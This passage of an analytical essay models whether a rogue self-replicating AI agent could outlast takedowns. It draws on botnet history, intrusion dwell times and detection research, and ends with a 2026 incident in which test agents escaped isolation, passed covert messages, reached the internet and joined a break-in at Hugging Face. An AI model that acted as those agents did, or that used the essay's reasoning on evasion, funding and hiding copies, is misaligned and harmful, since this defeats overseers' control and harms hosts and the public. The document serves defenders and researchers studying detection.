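Replacing lost copies first requires money, so the copies have to earn more than they cost to run. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. As an illustration, a copy with both figures would earn $200 a week, cost $168 and have $32 left over. If copies last ten weeks on average, each can save $320 in its lifetime, so the lineage can keep up its numbers only if a replacement costs no more than $320, including deposits and failed attempts. If watchers double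 the takedown rate, copies last five weeks on average and the limit falls to $160. Takedowns therefore remove copies and also shorten the time each one has to save for its successor.

Even that surplus might not last. Some participants in online discussions of rogue replication point out that companies would be running similar agents legally, and that competition would push the price of the work down to roughly the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent would then have nothing left over for replacements. Qu and colleagues reply to doubts about self-funding that a narrow speciality or occasional profitable periods would be enough. That could support a few copies, but it is less clear that it could support the continual growth that makes a lineage safe, because every new copy would compete for customers in the same narrow market.

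The evidence is weak both for and against agents being able to earn money. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard, but newer models are much more capable. Some developers are already trying to build agents that cover their running costs with their own earnings. Sigil, the creator of a project called Automaton, describes it as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". Sigil also reported buying more servers for a related cloud service. If an agent's copies all rented from one such service, the service's owner could stop them all, however much money they had.

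Suppliers can also make lost copies harder to replace, because a replacement usually needs a new account and the supplier may ask who is opening it. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, but it was still a proposal in March 2025. More recent measures have come from the effort to keep advanced chips from China. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that in November the US government issued a rule to stop companies from getting around its export controls by renting chips remotely. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds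 Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, now asks smaller cloud companies for lists of their customers before it allocates any chips.

None of these measures targets rogue agents, and an agent that rented a few older processors in a country with lax rules might never encounter them. But they show that suppliers of the best chips face growing pressure to know who is using them. Qu and colleagues argue that such central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread its copies across providers and countries. But prevalence and existence are hard to separate when a population depends on its numbers to survive. If stricter checks cut λ from 0.15 to 0.09, the agent is certain to die out as long as the checks hold and nobody starts it again.

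The third requirement is a machine that can run the model. The files of the largest models are hundreds of gigabytes or more, and running one requires expensive processors with a lot of memory. Moving such files between machines is slow and produces traffic that a provider may notice. Copies of a smaller model would be easier to replace because they could run in many more places, but they would probably be worse at earning money and adapting when defenders responded, and replacement depends on both abilities.

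In a simple extension of the model, replacement can fail to keep up with losses if it exposes the copies that attempt it. Take the example with λ = 0.15 and μ = 0.10, and suppose that one new copy in three leads watchers to the copy that made it. This raises the takedown rate by 0.05 a week to 0.15, so the lineage no longer meets the criterion. The agent could get back ahead of its losses by raising λ above 0.15, but each increase would also raise μ by a third as much. If every new copy exposed its maker, no rate of replacement would be enough.

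Nobody has measured λ or μ for an agent outside human control. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) breaks replication down into component abilities, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a simulation in which an automated process keeps shutting services down, but neither gives a weekly rate for the model. The criterion therefore helps identify what one would need to know, but it is a poor basis for predicting which side would win.

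Replication does weaken the lasting requirement from never being caught to never losing every copy. If replacement runs well ahead of takedown and copies are lost one at a time, a few dozen copies could meet this weaker requirement for longer than anyone needs to plan for. But the agent must still meet it every week it exists, and if one event could remove most of the copies together, a large population would offer much less protection than is implied by (μ/λ)^n, the probability of eventually losing all n copies when each is taken down at rate μ and replicates at rate λ.

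## Are copies caught one at a time or together?

In the birth-death model, copies are lost independently of each other, so ten copies are much safer than one. If one event can eliminate all ten, the agent's survival depends mainly on how often such events happen. Much of the disagreement over whether a rogue agent would last is about that frequency.

### A ceiling that extra copies can't raise

A common-cause loss is one event that removes many or all copies together. Suppose that events removing every copy happen at a constant rate of c a week. The lineage can still be running at time T only if no such event has happened by then, and the chance of that is exp(−cT). Therefore

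P(lineage survives to time T) ≤ exp(−cT)

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of copies. If c is 2% a week, the lineage has at most a 35% chance of lasting a year and a 12% chance of lasting two, whether it has ten copies or a million. Replacing lost copies protects an agent from the hazard each copy faces but not from c, and the risk from c accumulates over time just as the risk from that hazard did.

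Events that leave survivors are much less serious. If each copy in a lineage produces an average of 0.15 new copies a week and disappears at a rate of 0.10 a week, the lineage grows by about 5% a week. Losing 90% of its copies would set it back 46 weeks, and losing 99% would set it back 92. At these rates, a large lineage that lost 90% of its copies every two years would still grow on average. A takedown has to be complete, or frequently repeated, to do lasting damage to a lineage that can replace its losses.

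### What copies have in common

Copies share several things that could lead from the discovery of one copy to the discovery of many. The simplest is a hosting account. A hosting company that closes an account stops every machine rented under it, even if the company doesn't know what they were running.

Payment routes can connect copies that have separate accounts. In the earlier example, the investigators who followed the rent payments to Alder would also have found the copy at Birch if the same wallet had paid both hosting companies.

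Copies that communicate leave a record of where the others are, or at least where they can be reached. A channel for sending instructions or updates to every copy is especially dangerous for a lineage, because anyone who takes control of it can reach every copy.

Copies run the same weights even if they have never been in contact. Investigators who seize one can study how it behaves, and an input that makes it stop or reveal itself will probably work on the rest.

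Copies could all fail together without anyone discovering them. They could go bankrupt in the same month if the price of the work they sell fell, or stop running in the same hour if they all adopted a faulty change.

An agent could reduce these links by keeping its copies' money separate and avoiding contact between them, but the copies then couldn't help one another through difficult periods, warn one another or share what they had learned. They would also lose the cooperation that allowed a large population to grow in Crawley and Tanaka's model. They would still have the same weights, however carefully they kept apart.

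### More copies, more discoveries

So far c has been a fixed number, but it may depend on how many copies there are. Suppose a lineage has N copies, watchers find each one with probability h a week, and each discovery has a probability p of exposing the whole lineage. The chance of getting through T weeks without full exposure is

(1 − hp)^(NT) ≈ exp(−NhpT)

so c is now roughly Nhp, and doubling the number of copies doubles it. With 100 copies and a weekly hazard of 1%, watchers find at least one copy in 63% of weeks. If 5% of discoveries expose the whole lineage, its chance of lasting a year is about 7%. With only 10 copies it is about 77%.

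The next table extends the example. Its last three columns give the chance of lasting a year for different values of p, the share of discoveries that expose every copy.

| Copies | Weeks with at least one discovery | p = 0 | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 2% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost 100% | 95% | 77% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 59% | 7% |
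| 1,000 | Almost all | Almost 100% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

A second copy greatly improves the chance of survival, because watchers would have to find both in the same week. If p is 5%, each copy beyond the second lowers that chance. If p is 1%, a lineage of 100 copies is no safer than a single copy.

These figures assume that the lineage replaces each lost copy within the week and otherwise keeps its numbers constant. They also assume that a discovery exposes either one copy or all of them, and that watchers shut down every copy they expose. If replacement took longer, the best number of copies would be somewhat higher than two. If watchers couldn't stop every copy they exposed, every figure in the last two columns would be too low.

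Growth makes the trade-off harsher. In the birth-death model, a lineage that starts with ten copies, with λ at 0.15 and μ at 0.10, has a 99% chance of still running after a year, but it would go through about 250 takedowns in that time. If one takedown in twenty exposed every copy, the lineage's chance of lasting the year would be less than 1%. The model's conclusion that a lineage becomes safer as it ages would also no longer hold, because a lineage that kept growing would eventually be certain to have a takedown that exposed every copy.

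This argument is weak because it assumes that p is fixed. In a large lineage, each copy might be linked to only a few others, so finding it would expose a handful of copies rather than thousands. If p fell in proportion as N rose, size would make no difference to c. If p fell faster, larger lineages would be safer. So the argument that numbers protect a lineage holds only if the lineage becomes less connected as it grows, while still finding money and machines for all its copies. Nobody has measured p for AI agents, but there is a long record of attacks on other software that spreads.

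### What happened to botnets

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. Some analysts of autonomous hacking agents compare a rogue AI population to a botnet running on AI chips. They expect such a population to be hard to remove permanently, because taking down one cluster of machines could leave others able to rebuild it.

Comparing rogue AI agents to botnets needs care, because most botnet takedowns cut the bots off from their operators rather than removing the malicious software from the machines. That is usually enough to stop a criminal business, but a rogue AI agent has no operator to be cut off from.

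Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, shows how much the two results can differ. It appeared in November 2008, and by late October 2009 the number of infected systems had passed seven million, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how defenders took control of the worm from the attackers. Every day, each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 newly generated web domains. The attackers needed to register only one of these, so the defenders had to block them all. An alliance of companies, researchers and domain registries began blocking them in early 2009.

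In the contest over the Conficker botnet, it was the defenders who had to succeed every day. They made small mistakes twice in March, which the attackers used to reach part of the botnet and install a version that generated 50,000 domains a day. According to their own review (Conficker Working Group, 2010), the defenders had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries to block those domains. They mostly succeeded, and the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet.

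The infections lasted far longer. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years later. After a peak around the end of 2010, infections fell by a median of 37% a year across the 62 countries studied, or about 0.9% a week. The decline was smooth, which they took as evidence that people cleaned machines at a constant rate and "non-simultaneously". National cleanup campaigns had no visible effect on the rate. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about thirty years to fall to one.

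Conficker's creators therefore lost control of nearly all their bots at once, but the copies disappeared one by one. A bot that can't receive instructions is of little use to a criminal. A copy of an AI agent that lost contact with the others would still have the model and could keep choosing its own actions, so a similar takedown would disrupt a lineage without ending it.

Police used the Emotet malware's own update system to disable its copies together. Emotet first appeared in 2014 and grew into a service that gave other criminals access to the computers it had infected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that it infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police outside the United States, working with the FBI, gained access to Emotet's servers and replaced the malware on them with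 their own file. Infected computers were programmed to download updates from those servers, and the new file was designed to cut them off from Emotet's operators.

Emotet returned within ten months. Security Affairs' *Operation Reacharound* reports that on 14 November 2021, researchers saw another botnet, TrickBot, start installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counts about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries by the following March. The daily numbers were still below the earlier botnet's. Emotet's operators had also changed its encryption and some of its other functions.

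What survived the takedown was mainly people outside the botnet who had the code, knew how to run the business and had partners willing to help. A rogue AI lineage would by definition have no such people, though someone who had kept the weights could still start a new lineage.

A botnet without a central server should be harder to remove in one operation, and Sality was one of the best examples. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and later became a network in which infected machines passed instructions directly to one another. At its peak it gave its operator access to up to a million machines, according to Europol figures in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). It kept spreading without any effort by the operator because people kept sharing infected files.

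On 31 August 2026, a joint operation by the security company CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation and several countries' authorities cut off the remaining machines in the Sality botnet. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the operation worked even though Sality had no central server, because every bot trusted any machine that answered correctly. Defenders could therefore join the network and feed false entries into the lists the bots used to find one another. The operator could not fix this, because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Sality consisted of two separate networks with different cryptographic keys, but both ran the same underlying code, and the operation disabled both.

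The authorities also seized web domains in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. They announced no arrests, and Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, notes that the operator might try to rebuild. The network's more than 15,000 machines lost contact with the operator, but their owners still have to remove the malware.

The Sality botnet supports both sides of the dispute. Its copies shared a weakness that redundancy could not remove. But it ran for 23 years before the takedown, and Europol traced the work behind that operation back to 2017, according to Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. A shared weakness is fatal only after someone has found it and organised enough people to exploit it.

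The strongest evidence for replacement comes from Mozi, a botnet that emerged in 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a file that removed the malware from infected devices and took its place. Many people described this as a complete takedown. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025, not far below the average of about 17,000 that other researchers had reported for 2022.

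Mohammed and colleagues saw no new instructions or new versions of the malware, so nobody appeared to be running it. The median infection lasted only about ten hours, but infected devices kept finding others to infect, and the population stayed roughly constant. This matches the birth-death model, in which a lineage can survive very heavy losses. The malware also survived a common-cause loss, because that loss did not remove every copy.

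Mozi may still be vulnerable to another one. Only 83 devices, about 0.02% of those observed, stayed active the whole time the researchers tracked connections, and 71% of the other devices had at least one of them in their contact lists. Mohammed and colleagues think that removing such well-connected devices could seriously damage the network's communications. The infections might still spread, because every infected device carries its own copy of the malware.

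Two other operations in 2026 give less complete evidence. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* describes self-replicating malware whose operators had several separate ways of sending it instructions, including a public blockchain. The defenders cut off all of these channels at the same time. Fadilpašić's (2026) *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* describes a June operation that froze money and servers and had three targets, including StealC, a program that steals passwords. Less than five months later, police were dismantling StealC networks again, according to Otto's (2026) *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

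### How far the comparison holds

These cases give only a very wide range for c. The first blow against the whole network came about three months after Conficker appeared, four years after Mozi did, six or seven years after Emotet and 23 years after Sality. A rate of 2% a week, which means an average wait of 50 weeks, falls within that range, but the range is too wide to support it. These botnets were also unusually successful. Many others must have died out before anyone studied them, so typical malware probably lasts less time than these cases suggest.

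A large AI model would be at a disadvantage compared with a botnet. Botnet programs run for free on other people's machines and are small enough for a home router. Mozi could survive losing half its infections within hours because the internet has so many poorly protected devices. The processors that a large model needs are scarce and mostly belong to companies that monitor how customers use them. An agent that broke into these machines would slow their owners' work and raise their electricity use, while one that rented them would leave payment records. Its lineage would therefore probably have far fewer copies than a botnet and depend on far fewer suppliers, each of which could cut off many copies at once.

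The agent's main advantage over these botnets is that it could adapt. Sality's bots followed the same rules for 20 years, which gave defenders plenty of time to study them, and Mozi still attacks old flaws that device owners could in principle fix. Conficker adapted for a time, but only because people rewrote it. After defenders blocked the 250 domains it used each day, the next version used 50,000. A capable AI agent could make such changes itself, and each surviving copy might make different ones, so the copies would share fewer weaknesses.

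Adaptation helps copies most when defenders shut them down gradually and the survivors can learn from the losses. It helps much less when defenders shut down many copies at once, because the copies have nothing to react to until the operation begins. Defenders who have found several copies therefore have a reason to look for the rest before they act. In the meantime, the copies they have found keep running and may do harm or make more undetected copies.

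## How quickly are hidden operations found, and does the risk fall with time?

Nobody has measured a rogue AI agent's risk of being found. The closest evidence comes from operations that people try to hide, such as break-ins to company networks, hijacked cloud accounts and scam websites on rented servers. Data on these cases give a rough idea of how quickly hidden operations are found, but they leave out any that were never found.

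### Intruders in company networks

Security firms call the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection the dwell time. Among the targeted attacks that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

Victim organisations noticed 52% of these intrusions themselves. Outsiders alerted them to another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom. The median time to discovery was nine days when the victim noticed and 25 days when an outsider did, according to a summary on longform.social. An agent that rents its machines has no victim whose security staff are watching them, so the 25-day figure is probably the better guide.

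Some intrusions last far longer. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions lasted a median of 122 days, as did those by North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. An agent that funded itself through freelance work would be doing something quite similar. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access through poorly monitored network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

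If each figure came from a constant hazard, it would imply the following:

| Time before detection | Weekly hazard | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 29% | 1 in 70 million |
| 25 days (median, outsider noticed) | 18% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 3.9% | 13% |
| 393 days (mean, BRICKSTORM) | 1.8% | 40% |

The top row can't be right, because Mandiant regularly encounters intruders who have been inside a network for more than a year. Either some intruders face a much lower risk of detection than others, or the risk falls the longer an intrusion lasts.

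### Hijacked accounts and abuse reports

Criminals who hijack cloud accounts often use them to mine cryptocurrency, which, like running a language model, takes a lot of computing power. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and was detected by Amazon's own monitoring. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first detection to the same day. If both are right, Amazon noticed the campaign on the day it began, but the miners were running within ten minutes of the break-in and the campaign was still going on in December.

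That is impressive, but it applies to the discovery of a campaign, not of each hijacked account. There are few figures for how long a typical hijacked account goes unnoticed. Mining on someone else's account also leaves the owner with an unexpected bill, which can reveal the hijacking. An agent that rented and paid for machines in its own name, or an invented one, would not leave anyone else with such a bill.

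A rented server is more likely to attract attention through complaints, and hosting companies vary widely in how they handle them. In *ReDence* (2026), researchers ran an automated scam detector over 552,809 websites during four weeks in October, confirmed 4,042 scams and reported each one to its hosting company. The share of these sites that were unavailable rose from 17.7% at first to 41.3% after seven days, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase their reports had caused. Of the 71 providers they contacted, 27 never replied, 18 only acknowledged the report, and 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down a total of 583 sites.

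How quickly scam sites disappeared depended heavily on the kind of scam. Within a week, 80% of the sites impersonating banks were gone, with a median time of about 40 hours. For home-improvement scams, the figures were 22% and more than six days. Abuse teams seem to act fastest on the kinds of abuse they already know well, and few would recognize a rogue AI agent.

The same experiment provides some evidence that different watchers tend to detect the same targets. Four widely used browser protection tools each recognised between 15% and 20% of the scam sites at first. If their successes had been independent, at least one tool would have recognised about 52% of the sites, but the actual figure was only 27.5%. The earlier calculation for a cloud provider, a payment firm and the police may overstate the risk of detection in the same way, though probably by less, because a cloud provider and a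 payment firm have less information in common than two browser tools do.

Other measurements range from an hour to several weeks. abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) describes a project that automatically notified networks when they hosted sites spreading malware. Hosts took just over three days on average to remove the sites, according to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*. About 16% of the hosts averaged under six hours, and the slowest averaged more than ten days.

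Two studies of phishing looked at domain names, which registrars control, rather than servers. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. Those domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains it hadn't reported, so the reports made little difference. Registrars may already have been using lists of malicious domains from elsewhere. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains were removed an average of 11.5 days after they were detected. These figures differ too much for any one of them to represent the speed of the whole system.

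The most detailed account of how a host handles complaints comes from a firm with a bad reputation. Dutch investigators raided it in 2020 and later gave researchers access to its records. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyses 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years. The company notified the customer concerned about only 2.6% of them, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints, with a median delay of 48 hours.

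The company responded mainly to people who could hurt its business. Spamhaus, which publishes a blocklist that can stop a host's customers from sending email, got a response to 84% of its reports about servers controlling botnets. Automated complaints from the targets of password-guessing attacks rarely got a response. This firm doesn't show how the average host behaves, but an agent looking for somewhere to run would have no reason to choose an average one. Notifying the customer would also be a poor remedy if the customer were the agent, because it would mainly warn the agent.

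### The operations nobody found

Published dwell times cover only the intrusions that someone eventually discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions begin in a year. Defenders find 60 of them, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and never find the other 40. The median for all 100 is the day by which defenders have found 50, which is about day 36 if the 60 discoveries followed a constant hazard. If defenders found only 40 of the 100, the published median could still be 14 days, even though the typical intrusion would never be found.

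Ransomware shortens the figures further. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion, so they chose when the dwell time ended. A rogue agent trying to survive would not normally reveal itself. Some bias also lengthens the figures, because companies rarely hire outside investigators for an intrusion that their software blocked within minutes. On balance, the published medians probably make hidden operations look easier to find than they are, but nobody knows by how much.

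To estimate how many scams its detector had missed, *ReDence* checked a random sample of 2,000 of the 548,755 websites that the detector had cleared as harmless, and found one scam. That suggests the detector missed about 270 in all, although with only one case to go on, the true number could be under ten or as high as 1,500. Even if it missed 1,500, the detector found nearly three-quarters of the scams in that collection of sites.

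Websites are public, so anyone can check a random sample of them. A similar check for rogue agents would require inspecting the machines of randomly chosen cloud customers, most of whom would have the right to object. Without such a check, finding no rogue agents is weak evidence that there are none.

### Does surviving for months make an agent safer?

An agent that has gone unnoticed for months does not necessarily face a lower risk of being found than when it started. Suppose 1,000 unconnected agents start on the same day. Half have a 20% chance of being found each week while they remain hidden, the other half have a 1% chance, and no agent's chance ever changes.

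| Weeks since the start | Remaining at 20% hazard | Remaining at 1% hazard | Average hazard in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 164 | 475 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 54 | 452 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 6 | 409 | 1.3% |

As in the earlier example with two possible hazards, the average hazard falls only because of a selection effect, in which watchers catch the more exposed agents first.

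Someone who learns that a particular agent has lasted ten weeks should still lower their estimate of its risk of being found, because there is now an 89% chance that it belongs to the 1% group. Its survival is evidence that it was well hidden from the start, but surviving did not make it any harder to find.

The difference between a real and an apparent fall in the hazard doesn't affect predictions of how many agents will last a year, but it matters a great deal to defenders. If individual agents become harder to find over time, a search in the first few weeks is much more useful than a later one. If the fall is only a selection effect, the well-hidden agents are as hard to find in their first week as in their fortieth, and a burst of early searching will mostly catch clumsy agents that would soon have been caught anyway.

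Mandiant's figures, a median of 14 days before detection with some intrusions lasting more than a year, fit both explanations. They could reflect a mixture of noisy criminals and patient spies, or a risk of detection that falls for every intruder after the first two weeks.

### The parallel dispute over long tasks

The disagreement between Ord and Zhao over AI agents' success rates depends on the same selection effect. Their reasoning also applies to hidden agents, but none of their numbers do, because they measure failure at a task rather than detection.

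The constant hazard that Ord proposed in 2025 is a special case of the Weibull curve, on which the chance of getting through a time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale, and k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falls over time (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, which changed Ord's mind in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and a value of about 0.37 for humans.

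The value of k greatly affects the chance of lasting a long time. With a median of 14 days, the chance of lasting a year is 1 in 70 million if k is 1 and roughly 1 in 130 if k is 0.6. Extrapolating from short dwell times to long ones therefore depends heavily on k, but short dwell times provide little evidence of its value.

In November 2026, Zhao objected that differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard. This objection also applies to k. In a model where some tasks are harder than others throughout, a fitted value of 0.6 means only that the true value is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within every task, the fit still gave a k of 0.53.

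Running the same task more than once can distinguish the explanations. In the example with two groups of agents, an agent picked at random has a 51% chance of lasting ten weeks. If two copies of the same agent ran under the same conditions and watchers caught them independently, both would last ten weeks 41% of the time, because the copies would share either a high hazard or a low one. If all agents instead faced an identical hazard that fell with time, both copies would last only 26% of the time, which is 51% squared.

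Zhao derives from this that if hazards are constant within each task but differ between tasks, two attempts at the same task both last a given time exactly as often as one attempt lasts twice as long. If the hazard falls within each task, they do so less often. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated attempts to correct the METR estimates and got values of k above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task. Both analyses depend on the prefix assumption, which failed in Zhao's own experiments.

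The test would be harder to apply to rogue agents because it requires copies that are caught independently of each other. Copies that share an account or wallet may disappear together for that reason alone, and losing two in the same week could then be mistaken for evidence that the agent was badly hidden. Since survival records are unlikely to settle the question, it is better to ask what would make an agent's risk of being caught change over time.

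### What could lower or raise the hazard

Learning could lower the risk of detection over time, since an agent might discover which activities lead to questions and stop doing them. But it would get little useful feedback, because companies that review an account and take no action seldom tell the customer. The clearest lesson would come from losing a copy, which an agent could learn from only if it had other copies.

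A normal-looking record could help more. A customer who has paid every invoice for a year looks like thousands of others, and the host has a reason to keep the business. At the company that Bijmans and colleagues studied, one long-standing customer drew more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and password-guessing attacks and never lost its account. Mandiant similarly found that intruders who lasted over a year often used legitimate credentials and the victim's own administrative tools, which made their activity look like ordinary work.

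A lineage that survives by replacing lost copies gets much less of this benefit, because each new copy may need a new account with no history. In the birth-death model, if each copy makes 0.15 new ones a week, the average copy in a steadily growing lineage is less than seven weeks old, however long the lineage has existed. The more an agent treats its machines as disposable, the less it can build up a trusted record on them.

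Growth raises the risk of discovery, because more copies mean more discoveries and each discovery may expose other copies. Stored records could raise the risk even for an agent that never grows. Suppose every week of an agent's activity leaves a trace in some company's logs, and each stored week adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of someone finding the agent in any given week. If companies delete logs after 13 weeks, the weekly risk climbs to 0.65% and stays there. The agent then has a 74% chance of avoiding discovery in its first year and, if it does, a 71% chance of avoiding it in its second. If companies keep the logs indefinitely, those chances are about 50% and 12%.

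The numbers are invented, but 13 weeks is close to normal practice, since many organisations keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that such logs cannot show how an intruder got in nearly 400 days ago, and recommends keeping records for much longer. An agent's early mistakes are therefore likely to disappear from the record at present, though the companies that hold the logs could change this by keeping them longer.

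Long log retention would also let defenders apply new detection methods to past activity. If they learned to recognise some trait of AI agents, they could search last year's logs for it, and an agent can't change records it doesn't control. To stay hidden, it would have to act, even in its first month, in ways that detectors built long afterwards would miss.

A well-publicised incident, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, could raise the risk of being found for every agent at once, including those that had made no mistakes. Hosts and payment firms might look again at customers they had ignored for years. The extra attention would probably fade, but an agent that needs to survive for a decade has to avoid being found after every such incident.

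The factors that lower the risk of detection mostly favour an agent that stays small, keeps the same accounts and does unremarkable work. Its risk may well fall after the first few weeks and then stay low as long as logs are kept only briefly and nobody is looking. The risk is more likely to rise for an agent that is growing towards the thousands of copies that people worry about most.

### Looking for rogue agents on purpose

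In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders might use mainly public information to search for AI systems beyond human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety. They listed 12 kinds of trace that such a system could leave and recommended three as priorities.

One priority for detection is conversations with AI systems that users post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 of these from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as AI systems deceiving users or getting around safeguards. Another priority is mismatches between what a system tells its operators and what it does. The third is records of internet connections and hosting, which might reveal an AI system making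 unexpected contacts or copying itself.

Posted conversations and operators' reports are well suited to detecting an AI system that an institution has deployed and gradually lost control of. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more urgent danger because it requires no new capabilities. Watchers would learn much less from these sources about a replicating agent, which has no operator to mislead and few users likely to post its conversations. Infrastructure records matter most for detecting such an agent, and Bollinger and colleagues rate this kind of detection as highly valuable but hard for outsiders to achieve. A rogue agent's traffic looks much like the automated traffic of legitimate businesses.

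Bollinger and colleagues are most hopeful about detection by the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on one of these companies must send it a request for every step of its reasoning, which they call the "single most reliable structural detection point currently available". A copy that runs on its own weights sends no such requests. They expect this gap to matter less as AI systems gain more of their ability from computing power used while the model is running, which would tie the best agents to large providers. That may hold for the very best agents, but one using a published model a few months behind would escape this kind of monitoring. Whoever rented it the processors could still notice it.

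They acknowledge that public sources can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to private machines. They also haven't been able to test their list against a confirmed case. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would receive data from cloud companies. Of their recommendations, sharing this data would probably most increase a replicating agent's risk of being found, since they think unexpected replication, now hard to detect, would become fairly easy to detect if regulators could see the providers' records.

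## Does being noticed lead to being stopped?

Dwell time ends when somebody notices an intrusion, but the intruder may keep going for weeks afterward. In 2026, several groups of AI agents acted without their developers' permission, and people noticed some of these groups long before anyone stopped them. None of the agents was replicating outside human control, but these are the closest real cases of how people respond when an AI agent does something it shouldn't.

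### Four steps from sighting to shutdown

To shut down a hidden agent, somebody normally has to see its activity, recognise that it needs stopping, trace it to the machines where it runs, and act. The weekly hazard of shutdown is then

h = P(seen) × P(recognised | seen) × P(traced | recognised) × P(acted on | traced)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the four chances are 40%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The hazard is 3.6% a week, and the agent has a 15% chance of lasting a year. Anyone who looked only at the 40% would conclude that it had no realistic chance at all.

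Defenders can raise the hazard by improving any of the four steps. In this example, if someone always acted on a traced agent, the hazard would rise from 3.6% to 6%, even if no one got better at detecting the agent.

The formula leaves out cases where an agent is stopped without anyone suspecting it, such as when a host closes its account over an unpaid bill. These cases add to the hazard. But the weeks are not independent of each other. Someone who dismissed an alert last week will probably dismiss a similar one this week, so an agent that people have already seen and ignored may be safer than you would expect from the 3.6% figure.

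The steps also take time. If tracing takes three weeks and each copy makes 0.15 new ones a week, ten copies become about sixteen before anyone acts, and some of the addresses found in the first week may be out of date by the third.

### From a note in May to the Hugging Face break-in

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents inside isolated environments. Many of the agents were supposed to have no contact with one another and no internet access, but they got around both restrictions through an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

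OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some cases of forbidden internet access. However, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident in July were unaware of the message exchange and its significance.

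On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders linked it to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message exchange by a different route. These agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first exchange was running. Rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned, and OpenAI thinks this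 kind of training probably made the agents more likely to think of setting up an exchange.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new exchange and 700 of them joined the attack.

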